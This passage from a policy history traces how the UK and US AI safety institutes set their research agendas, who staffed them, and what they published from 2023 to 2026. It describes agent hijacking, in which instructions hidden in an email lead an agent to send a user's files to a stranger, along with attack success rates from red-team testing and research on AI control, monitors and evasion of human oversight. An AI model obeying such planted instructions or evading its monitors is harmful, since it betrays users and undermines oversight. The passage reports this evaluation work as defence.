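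The draft's central idea is marginal risk, the additional danger a model creates beyond what people could already do without it. A model that explains one step in making a weapon may add little if the person still needs rare materials, a laboratory and a way to deliver it. Existing controls on materials may matter more than anything in the model. The draft also warns that good scores on cheap, simple tests may not carry over to realistic conditions. People who work on weapons proliferation would recognize this reasoning, and accepting it doesn't require a view about the far future.

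The draft covers only deliberate misuse. A footnote excludes accidental harms, and a model that acted against its developers' wishes would probably fall on the excluded side, since no human would be misusing it. The institute had a wider mandate than this. Biden's order defined dangerous models by three example abilities:

- making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
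- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- allowing the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The draft quotes this definition in full. It has appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on the evasion of control. The institute had therefore dropped loss of control from its most detailed guidance while Biden was still president and Christiano was head of AI safety. Starting with misuse was practical because chemists and hackers already know what a dangerous act in their field looks like, whereas researchers had no comparable agreement about loss of control.

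The institute also published work that month on agent hijacking. An AI agent may read emails, files or websites while it carries out a user's request, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material. An agent summarising an inbox might obey a malicious email and send the user's files to a stranger. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old computer security problem, in which a system fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

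The staff took AgentDojo, a free test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, and fixed faults in it. They also added more serious attacks, such as stealing all of a user's cloud files. Working with British testers, they wrote new attacks for the upgraded Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. In a separate set of five attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% on the first attempt to 80% after 25 attempts. A model may therefore look secure against existing attacks and still be easy to hijack, particularly if an attacker can keep trying.

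Hijacking differs from the alignment problem that debate is meant to address, because a hijacked agent follows the wrong person's instructions, while a misaligned one pursues aims that nobody gave it. Both can lead an agent to do harm its user never wanted, so some defences, such as limiting what the agent can do without approval, may help with both.

### The instruction to study "demonstrable risks"

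When the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, it introduced the focus on "demonstrable risks". The department kept the voluntary evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the centre would do much of the same work as before. But the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that loss of control was missing.

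The word "demonstrable" can be read in two ways. If a tester only has to show that a model has a dangerous ability, self-replication qualifies, because RepliBench measures it. If the harm must already have happened, AI-assisted biological weapons would be hard to justify too. The department's examples, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, are a better guide to what it wanted. They match two of the three abilities in Biden's definition and leave out the third, the evasion of human control. They also leave out AI development, which the institute had tested in both rounds of 2024. But they were only examples, so the centre could still study other subjects.

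The announcement changed the wording more than the published work, since the January guidance had already left out loss of control. It mattered more for future work, because under Biden's order the institute could have taken up the evasion of control once it had better tests. Now its staff would have to argue that such work fitted the new priorities.

### Tests of Chinese models

The largest new line of work was assessing foreign models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for it, and in September CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had become popular worldwide that year. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

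The American models won on almost all of them. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* gives the main findings:

- The widest gaps were in software engineering and cyber tasks.
- DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use, and much easier to hijack or to talk out of their safeguards.
- They repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.
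- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which is almost elevenfold.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the security failings and censorship as possible risks to developers, consumers and national security. The hijacking tests continued the work of January 2025, and NIST later called hijacking a key focus for the centre. No earlier publication by the institute had anything like the measure of political narratives.

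The centre may not have been objective in this evaluation. It is supposed to promote American AI, so it has an obvious interest in finding American models better. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* noted that the centre described Chinese models as "adversary AI". The gap was probably real, though, since the British institute, which has no such task, also found newer Chinese models behind on cyber tasks in 2026.

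CAISI later assessed Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and in 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These assessments continued the comparison between Chinese and American models, which is relevant to trade and security policy but has little to do with whether any model pursues its developers' aims.

### Testing in 2026

The centre also continued to test American models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The new agreements allowed testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do when it did not refuse.

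The public has seen only a few of these evaluations. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, though the centre continued to publish other work. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre under a partnership that began in February 2025. Its 600 questions have answers that could be used for good or harm, and it is meant to help measure uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that about 30 leading models averaged 50% accuracy and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's research lead had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

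On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Marginal risk, the central idea of the 2025 misuse guidance, remained in use after a change of government and two changes of name.

### Where the work came from

The published work falls into three groups, although some items could go in more than one.

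| Closest origin | Published work |
|---|---|
| Concerns that ARC and METR had already raised | Tests of AI development in 2024, most directly the British tasks adapted from METR |
| Concerns of any national-security agency | Cyber and biology tests, misuse guidance, assessments of Chinese models, DualChem, the draft on uplift |
| Ordinary standards and security work | The Llama exercise with Britain and Singapore, agent-hijacking tests, an initiative on standards for AI agents |

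It is hardest to tell whether the AI development tests came from the same ideas. ARC's early tests checked whether an agent could install and improve itself, and a model that is good at machine-learning research might do that better. But NIST gave a plainer reason for the 2024 tests, saying that a model might help people make other software more capable. An economist or a defence planner could want to measure that too. The American tasks were ordinary engineering exercises, and none required a model to copy itself or escape supervision.

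The US institute's biology and chemistry tests are easier to explain without ARC's influence. Many people in the safety community worry that AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons, but ARC's replication tests did not cover this, and governments had been trying to prevent the spread of these weapons long before ARC existed. The same is true of cyberattacks, on which the National Security Agency could supply its own experts.

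ARC's influence is more plausible in how the American testers worked. In 2023 ARC Evals did not let models' refusals stop its tests, and developers later supplied CAISI with models that lacked safeguards for much the same purpose. Staff at both also warned that better tools or more time could reveal abilities their tests had missed. But security testers had similar habits before anyone tested language models, so this resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than the British institute's direct use of METR's tasks.

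The American institute has not published a test of alignment. It has no public counterpart to the British institute's RepliBench, safety-case sketches or research on debate. The closest it has come is its recent guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. These incidents could include a model exceeding its authorised limits, but also leaks and ordinary technical failures. The institute may have studied loss of control in evaluations it has not released, particularly the classified ones.

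## Would the institutes have studied the same risks without these researchers?

Regardless of who worked there, both institutes would probably have tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, because governments already wanted those tests. The British institute would probably also have listed loss of control as a risk, though it might have done much less about it. It would almost certainly not have researched debate as an AI safety method. The evidence for these judgments is indirect and consists of the order of events, the work of similar bodies abroad, and the subjects that are studied only where particular people work.

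Researchers' interests can match their institute's agenda for different reasons. The researchers may have chosen the agenda themselves. The institute may have settled it first and then hired people who knew the subject, and in 2023 few people outside the safety community had studied loss of control. Or something else may have shaped both the agenda and the researchers' decisions to join, such as the success of ChatGPT, which alarmed ministers and made government work look more urgent to researchers. All three explanations can be true of the same institute. Irving joined a body that already listed loss of control among its concerns, and then helped turn that concern into a research programme.

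### Which came first

The British government's interests changed within a few months. Its March 2023 white paper on AI discussed threats to privacy, human rights and physical safety, according to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023). In May, Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to talk about safety. By the time Sunak announced his summit in June, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers at that point as "in a state of panic".

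The Taskforce did not begin hiring until July. Of the department's frontier AI researchers, only Nitarshan Rajkumar had arrived early enough to influence the change of direction from inside government.

The documents from that autumn are harder to interpret, because by September David Krueger was helping to plan the Taskforce's research, Paul Christiano sat on its advisory board, and ARC Evals was a partner. On 19 October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak wanted other governments to acknowledge that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The summit's joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed two weeks later, partly did so. The signatories expressed concern about deliberate misuse and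 about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and wrote that fairness, bias and privacy also needed attention.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed similar risks for the new body, including cyberattacks, chemical weapons, chatbots that give biased advice, and false content that reduces public trust. The government attributed the fear of losing control of AI to "some experts" and did not adopt it as its own view.

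The declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent" comes from alignment research, and the Taskforce's researchers or advisers may have supplied it, but no public drafting record shows whether they did. The order of events is clearer for Irving and Christiano. Irving started in April 2024, five months after the institute published its list. President Biden's executive order named the evasion of human control as a dangerous ability more than five months before the Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment.

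AI companies were turning to the same risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 covered catastrophic misuse and models that act autonomously. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The institutes needed the companies' cooperation to access their models, so they had a practical reason to test for dangers the companies already recognised.

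However, the companies had ties to the safety community. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped to propose debate, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help with the policy. The extinction statement also came from this community, as its organiser was the Center for AI Safety, which soon became a Taskforce partner. The dates are evidence against the idea that newly hired researchers persuaded a reluctant government to study extreme risks, but members of the same community may have persuaded ministers before any of them had a government job.

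### Ties, grants and policy posts

Several journalists made that argument in autumn 2023. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which reports an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, is the most detailed on the Taskforce. It documents several ties that the official announcements left out:

- Krueger was a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, and had helped to obtain a $2.4m grant from Open Philanthropy for Mila, the Canadian institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Byline Times also wrote that he had personally received about $2.3m from effective-altruist bodies.
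- Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. In 2017, when it gave $30m to his employer, OpenAI, he was sharing a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC.
- Christiano was a director of the nonprofit Ought, which received $5m in 2022 from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX.

These details are better evidence of links to effective altruism than anything VentureBeat cited in its report on the dispute over Christiano at NIST, because readers can check whether someone mentored for 80,000 Hours or advised Open Philanthropy. The $2.3m figure is harder to interpret because Byline Times did not break it down. If it consisted of research grants, much of it would have paid for students and computing at Krueger's university.

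The investigation also covered people with no such ties. It criticised Bengio because Mila had received about $10m from Google over several years, and Matt Clifford because DeepMind's founders had invested in his company. The article argues that talk of doom suits large companies because it distracts from the harm they already do. But it does not identify any Taskforce decision that a grant or friendship changed. DSIT did not respond when The Citizens asked how its conflict-of-interest policy worked in practice.

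Spiked's opinion column *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) made the accusation most harshly: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." It blamed subcultures that had grown with money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds. This account fits events poorly, because the heads of three leading AI companies, who were not fringe figures, also had the Prime Minister's attention.

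In Washington the concern was about who paid policy staff. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's spending on preventing harm from future AI models at more than $330m. She linked several new policy groups to effective altruism and argued that lawmakers also needed to hear from people outside "this bubble". Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. One had come to a senator's office straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements, but many of Politico's sources considered them a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight objected that fellows were working on policies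 in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

Lazzaro called this influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy publicly advertised for fellows, offering people with and without policy experience full funding for 6 or 12 months in a government office or think tank. But someone dealing with a Senate aide would not necessarily know who paid the aide's salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which ran a similar programme with Open Philanthropy's money, saw itself as filling a gap in expertise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes its reasoning that lawmakers had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy and would struggle again with AI. That may well be right, but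 an adviser who supplies missing expertise also has a view about which problems matter most.

Lazzaro's list of placements does not include NIST, but it does include the House Science Committee, which offers a small test of a fellow's influence. About two months after Lazzaro's article, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat signed the letter that criticised AI safety research and questioned NIST's planned partnership with RAND. If the fellow was promoting the safety community's priorities, the committee's leaders were not following them.

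The best evidence of outside influence on the American institute's mandate comes from RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed a "key executive action" due from the White House the following week, almost certainly Biden's order on AI. Matheny had sat on Horizon's advisory board and on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He may have exaggerated, since he was telling his own staff that their work mattered, and informing an order is much less than writing it. But if the claim is broadly true, people close to the safety community helped to shape the American agenda before the institute existed.

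Novara Media's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up* gives a British example that has much less to do with AI. A group called Labour for the Long Term gave Wes Streeting £30,000 for a policy adviser when he was shadow health secretary. The group told Novara that it did not align itself with longtermism or effective altruism.

AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* criticizes the money and influence behind the focus on advanced AI, but it also offers a milder explanation, that well-meaning technologists will naturally find the latest systems more interesting than "duller – but more immediate – harms". This preference would affect both company engineers and alignment researchers, whoever funded them.

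### Japan, Singapore and the European Union

Other governments created comparable bodies soon after the Bletchley summit, most of them led by people with different career backgrounds. If those bodies study the same risks, the presence of safety-community researchers explains less about why the UK and US institutes study them.

| Body | Technical leaders | Safety-community posts in their biographies | Main public work |
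|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung, Chris Summerfield | Irving: laboratory alignment teams; Leung: governance at OpenAI | Misuse, safeguards, autonomy, control, alignment, human influence |
| US institute, 2024 | Elham Tabassi, Paul Christiano | Christiano: ARC and OpenAI | Cyber, biology and software tests; misuse guidance |
| Japan's institute | Akiko Murakami, Kazuaki Nimura | None | Guides to testing, data quality, incident response, standards |
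| Singapore's institute | Lam Kwok Yan | None | Testing, safe model design, content assurance, governance |
| EU AI Office | Matthieu Delescluse, Alessandro Abate | None | Enforcing the EU's rules on general-purpose models |

Murakami, who directs the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), spent 16 years researching language processing and text mining at IBM. She then worked on IBM's Watson system and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan, where she became chief data officer, according to Stanford HAI's *Akiko Murakami*. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state in which people maintain safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The societal risks it covers are physical, psychological and economic.

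The institute's work follows from that definition. It has written guides to evaluating and attacking one's own AI system, and in September 2025 it released a free testing tool because companies lacked the specialist knowledge to turn the guides into tests. It has also published a data quality handbook and a framework for responding to incidents. Its working groups deal with healthcare, robots and certification, according to a July presentation (J-AISI, 2026). None of the main publications in that presentation is about a model that resists human control.

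Japan endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including its passage on control and alignment, but did not give its institute a programme on those risks. The institute's different staffing is one possible reason. Another is its purpose, which is to help Japanese companies and public bodies use AI safely. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, and its secretariat sits in an agency that promotes information technology. A director from an alignment nonprofit would have had to work with the same ministries and agencies.

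Singapore's institute is similar. Its director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a cybersecurity researcher at Nanyang Technological University. He has worked with police forces and banks and, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), consulted part-time for INTERPOL. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists the institute's initial interests as testing, the safe design and deployment of models, content assurance and governance. Safe design could include alignment research, but the centre presents Singapore's existing work on evaluation and testing as the institute's main contribution.

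The European Commission's AI Office is the most useful comparison because it deals with loss of control. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act names four severe risks for companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Yet the office's safety unit had no permanent head until an official with two decades in digital policy was appointed, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December 2025 in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. The lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is an Oxford professor who works on mathematical ways to verify that automated systems behave correctly, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Neither source mentions an alignment nonprofit or a laboratory safety team.

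This shows that a government body can take loss of control seriously without safety-community researchers in charge, but the EU may not have reached the subject independently. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the safety unit's early recruits included Jan Brauner, from Oxford and RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, from the British institute. At least two people also moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025. Britain coordinates a network in which ten governments, including Japan and Singapore, compare methods. Because ideas spread between these bodies, five of them studying the same risks is much weaker evidence than five independent cases would be.

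Funding also complicates the comparison. The British body began with £100m, more than double the AI Office's €46.5m. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, and a large institute can cover subjects that a small one has to leave out. Japan may help to separate the effects of money and staff. Its government plans to expand J-AISI to roughly the British institute's size, with a focus on security and evaluation, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. If J-AISI grows that much and still does no alignment research, a lack of money will seem a weaker explanation for the gap.

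The British and American institutes chose their researchers partly to suit their agenda. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both institutes treated recruiting people with experience at frontier AI companies as a key measure of success. Institutes that wanted to test the most advanced models had good reason to recruit from these companies, where the people who had thought hardest about dangerous models were often on safety teams.

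### Debate, safety cases and alignment grants

Some British work, most clearly the research on debate, is much harder to explain without particular people. None of the other four bodies lists debate among its research subjects. A government that wanted alignment research but had no strong opinion about methods could have chosen a more common one. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025, of which 761 (about 35%) were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. The next most common subjects were attacking models to find their weaknesses (19%) and training them to be aligned (18%). The British institute also works on model transparency, but it became a centre for the theory of debate after hiring one of the method's inventors.

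Safety cases are more ambiguous. They were already standard in British engineering, so officials might have asked AI companies for them even without alignment researchers on staff, although Krueger, Irving and others did much to develop the AI version. J-AISI approaches a related question through conformity assessment, in which an assessor checks a system against an agreed standard. This method suits a body whose staff write standards, but it would be difficult to apply to a model that might deliberately behave well during the check, which is the problem that interests alignment researchers.

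Alignment grants seem to depend more on someone starting a fund than on having safety-community researchers at every institute. The Canadian and Australian institutes both joined Britain's Alignment Project, so other governments were willing to support this research once Britain had set up a fund, even if they might not have created one themselves.

Christiano co-invented debate, so he was at least as likely as Irving to bring such work into government, yet the American institute has published nothing of the kind. It had much less money than its British counterpart, and its instructions emphasised national security. The British work on debate appears to have required the right researcher, but he also needed money and an employer that gave him some freedom to choose what to study.

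### Did present harms lose out?

Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* for a definition of safety that reflected "the wide variety of harms" from AI. Others objected to the kind of expertise that governments were using. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in *Science*, called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate as Britain was putting £100m into its Taskforce. A writer at the Edinburgh Futures Institute argued that no field had ever made a technology safer by narrowing its view of the expertise it needed.

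By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute had a more specific criticism, after speaking to dozens of people who worked on evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) gives three reasons why testing a model cannot establish that it is safe:

- Existing tests have technical weaknesses. A company can train a model on the test questions, for example, and the tests are particularly poor at showing effects on minority groups.
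- A small change to a product can alter its behaviour, so a test of one version may reveal little about the next.
- Safety depends on where and how people use a system. A drug trial can assume a known dose and patient, but a general model can end up in a search engine, a benefits office or a companion app.

This argument would apply to the institute no matter who worked there. A team of civil servants with no interest in extinction could still test a model without studying how a hospital uses it. The proposed remedies were joint work with the regulators of particular industries, studies of the government's own AI pilots, and legal powers to demand access and block a release. These would have required new laws and different partners more than different researchers.

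The safety field seems to favour the kind of evidence that worried these critics. *Whose Safety?* found that almost 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in real use. It also found that catastrophic risks were almost absent from the same papers, which makes it harder to blame this preference on a preoccupation with catastrophe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network with a shared jargon, a strong reliance on reputation and influence on policy out of proportion to its size. They also saw a risk that its members would come to think alike.

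The British institute only partly resembles the field these studies describe. Sunak had promised that it would examine "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The institute gave one of its research directorships to specialists in social effects, first Rumman Chowdhury and then Summerfield, neither of whom came from the safety community. The AI Security Institute still lists human influence among its research subjects.

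Some of that work uses the kind of evidence that the critics found lacking. In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the institute, reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. The techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A persuasion study of that size is hard to dismiss as speculation about the far future, and most of the researchers were social and cognitive scientists. It does not meet the Ada Lovelace Institute's request for studies of AI in particular workplaces and public services.

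The institute also gave its critics some say in a related project, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), for which it provided part of the secretariat. The report's outside reviewers included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. They could comment on the text, but reviewing it did not mean they agreed with it.

A ministerial decision eventually removed bias from the British institute's focus. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, maintained that the institute's work "won't change" when he renamed it in February 2025, but his department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" bias and had no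 clear plan to deal with it elsewhere. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) attributes the change to Britain's alignment with the new American government's priorities. There is no sign that the institute's alignment researchers asked for the change.

Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce and was by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, had a different objection. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025) feared that superficial checks would give military uses of frontier AI "a clean chit". She wanted evaluators to be independent of the companies they worked with. Her complaint would apply equally to an institute full of defence scientists, since it did not concern effective altruism.

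In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed tests for a future British AI bill, one of which concerned who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). Without such a law, ministers still decide, and they can widen or narrow the UK safety institute's subjects as Kyle did.

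## What changed for safety researchers at the UK institute after the 2024 election?

Alignment research at the UK institute continued after Labour won the July 2024 election. Ministers renamed the institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus, but by that summer it had an alignment team, a published research agenda and a grant fund. The leadership changed more, as the two senior leaders who had come from safety or governance work at AI companies both moved into advisory roles. Geoffrey Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving, and Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts that September.

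### The new name

During its first seven months, Keir Starmer's government made few changes to the institute's programme. In September 2024 the institute announced an invitation-only conference on companies' safety frameworks. In October it opened a grant scheme on systemic AI safety, worth up to £200,000 per project, to researchers in universities, industry and civil society. It also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with its US counterpart during this period.

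On 14 February 2025, DSIT announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security. The department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, while the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work "won't change".

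Each of those two statements was partly true, though they are hard to reconcile. The institute kept much of its work on society. Seven weeks after the announcement, it named the 20 winners of its systemic safety grants, and in June 2026 it still listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas. Its remit would still have covered a study of whether a chatbot could manipulate voters, but probably not one of whether the same chatbot gave worse advice to one ethnic group.

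The institute also partnered with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Khlaaf took this as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security.

Alignment researchers had less to fear from the new wording than specialists in bias did. The institute's revised mission was to understand "the most serious risks" from AI and build a scientific evidence base for policymakers, and ministers had already accepted that some risks might come from the models themselves. On 11 March, less than four weeks after the renaming, the institute set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. By 6 May, when it released its research agenda, it had separate teams for safeguards, control and alignment. It launched its grant fund, the Alignment Project, in July.

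The renaming does not seem to have caused this growth, since Irving attributed the separate teams to differences between the risks. But the timing shows that the institute interpreted "security" in its new name broadly enough to cover alignment.

### An adviser in Downing Street and a director from GCHQ

Three changes at the top of the institute followed in the second half of 2025.

In August Starmer made Leung his adviser on AI. She succeeded Matt Clifford, who had left in June, and stayed on as the institute's chief technology officer. According to Capacity Media's *Ex-OpenAI exec named UK Prime Minister’s new AI advisor*, she reported directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Before joining the government, according to the article, she had spent over two years as head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, and then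 just under three years at OpenAI.

The appointment gave someone with a background in the governance of advanced AI direct access to the Prime Minister. But the adviser's job was much broader than safety. The government wanted her to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects, and she later worked on an AI agreement with Ukraine and on AI Growth Zones.

Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within DSIT to interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in September. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which broke the news in October, said the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency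 official as director* called it a step towards security and defence and "away from safety".

The first half of MLex's judgment is easier to defend. Beaumont's official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, describes him as a senior national security leader who had managed crises during major terrorist incidents. He had also led an AI research laboratory. He told Transformer that nobody knew what AI would look like in 10, 20 or 30 years and that government had to "resist false certainty", a view an alignment researcher could also have expressed.

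It is less clear that Beaumont moved the institute away from safety. He replaced a career civil servant, not a safety researcher, and Irving and Leung kept their jobs. The institute had also had ties to national security officials from the start, since the director of GCHQ sat on its first advisory board. In February 2026, under Beaumont, the institute announced 60 alignment grants and a fund that had grown to £27m.

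At this stage, safety researchers and security officials mostly had different jobs. Civil servants and intelligence officials ran the organisation, and people from company laboratories and universities directed much of its science. A director can still influence research through budgets and hiring, but there is too little public evidence to say how often Beaumont did.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times profile in The Indian Express, describes the staff as "a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers" from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It gives a total of roughly 100 employees, probably counting only technical staff, since the institute had about 250 people by August 2025. The staff included Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist who had chosen the institute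 over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. The team he led tries to break through models' safeguards, and had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The article does not mention alignment nonprofits, although the institute still lists nonprofit laboratories among the places where its staff have worked.

### Irving's account of two years in government

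In *Reflections on AISI*, published in May 2026, Irving wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He called the job his favourite to date and said he would continue to advise the institute.

At first he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases and 20% on broader advice, which ranged from the statistics of evaluations to forecasts of AI progress. By the end the proportions had reversed, with alignment taking about 20% of his time and the rest divided among most of the institute's research teams, mainly on catastrophic risk. Some of his favourite experiences were meetings where experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should deal with AI. He was the institute's best-known alignment researcher, but much of his influence probably came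 through advice that the public cannot see.

He connected this breadth to how far each risk had developed. Misuse was easier to study because companies already had defences that researchers could attack. When the institute began its research on AI control, no company had deployed defences against a model working against its developer, so the researchers had to run games in which one side built imaginary defences and the other tried to beat them. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors that check a model's actions without delaying them. Irving did not claim that the institute's research had led the companies to do so.

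He had also decided that he had underrated independent research when he left Google DeepMind. He wrote that some experiments still belong inside a company because they need very large-scale training or full access to the internals of the most capable models. But people who do that research every day can easily come to think it is the only research that matters, which he blamed partly on company culture and "a dose of groupthink". So some of the institute's work was valuable because it took place in government, and some simply because the institute was an independent organisation with talented staff. A nonprofit could do the second kind of work just as well, which fits his next step.

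He was about to found such an organisation, so he had an interest in this argument, but some outside evidence supports it. The Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications, so many researchers outside the companies want to do this work, though that is little evidence of how good their results will be. The institute's attacks on safeguards are stronger evidence, because outsiders found major gaps in every leading model they tested.

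When Irving joined the institute, he argued that governments can avoid risky actions more easily if they have many safe and beneficial ones to choose from, and that the institute could increase their number. In 2026 he wrote that this range of options had seemed to shrink over the years but had "recently" expanded enormously. He gave no dates or causes. He added that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, because teams that get results by working differently tend to receive more freedom.

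This is one insider's view, in an essay that also invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. He was leaving as a leader but staying on as an adviser, so he had reasons to be kind about the institute. His remark that the space had contracted deserves more weight because it was unfavourable and did not help him recruit.

### The new leadership in 2026

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT almost at once. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the changes had divided experts. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, the reorganisation created a stronger centre for AI policy, but critics feared that the government would lose focus on AI safety. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned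 that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* It is not clear whether any institute staff left for that reason.

Several senior people did change jobs in the next two months:

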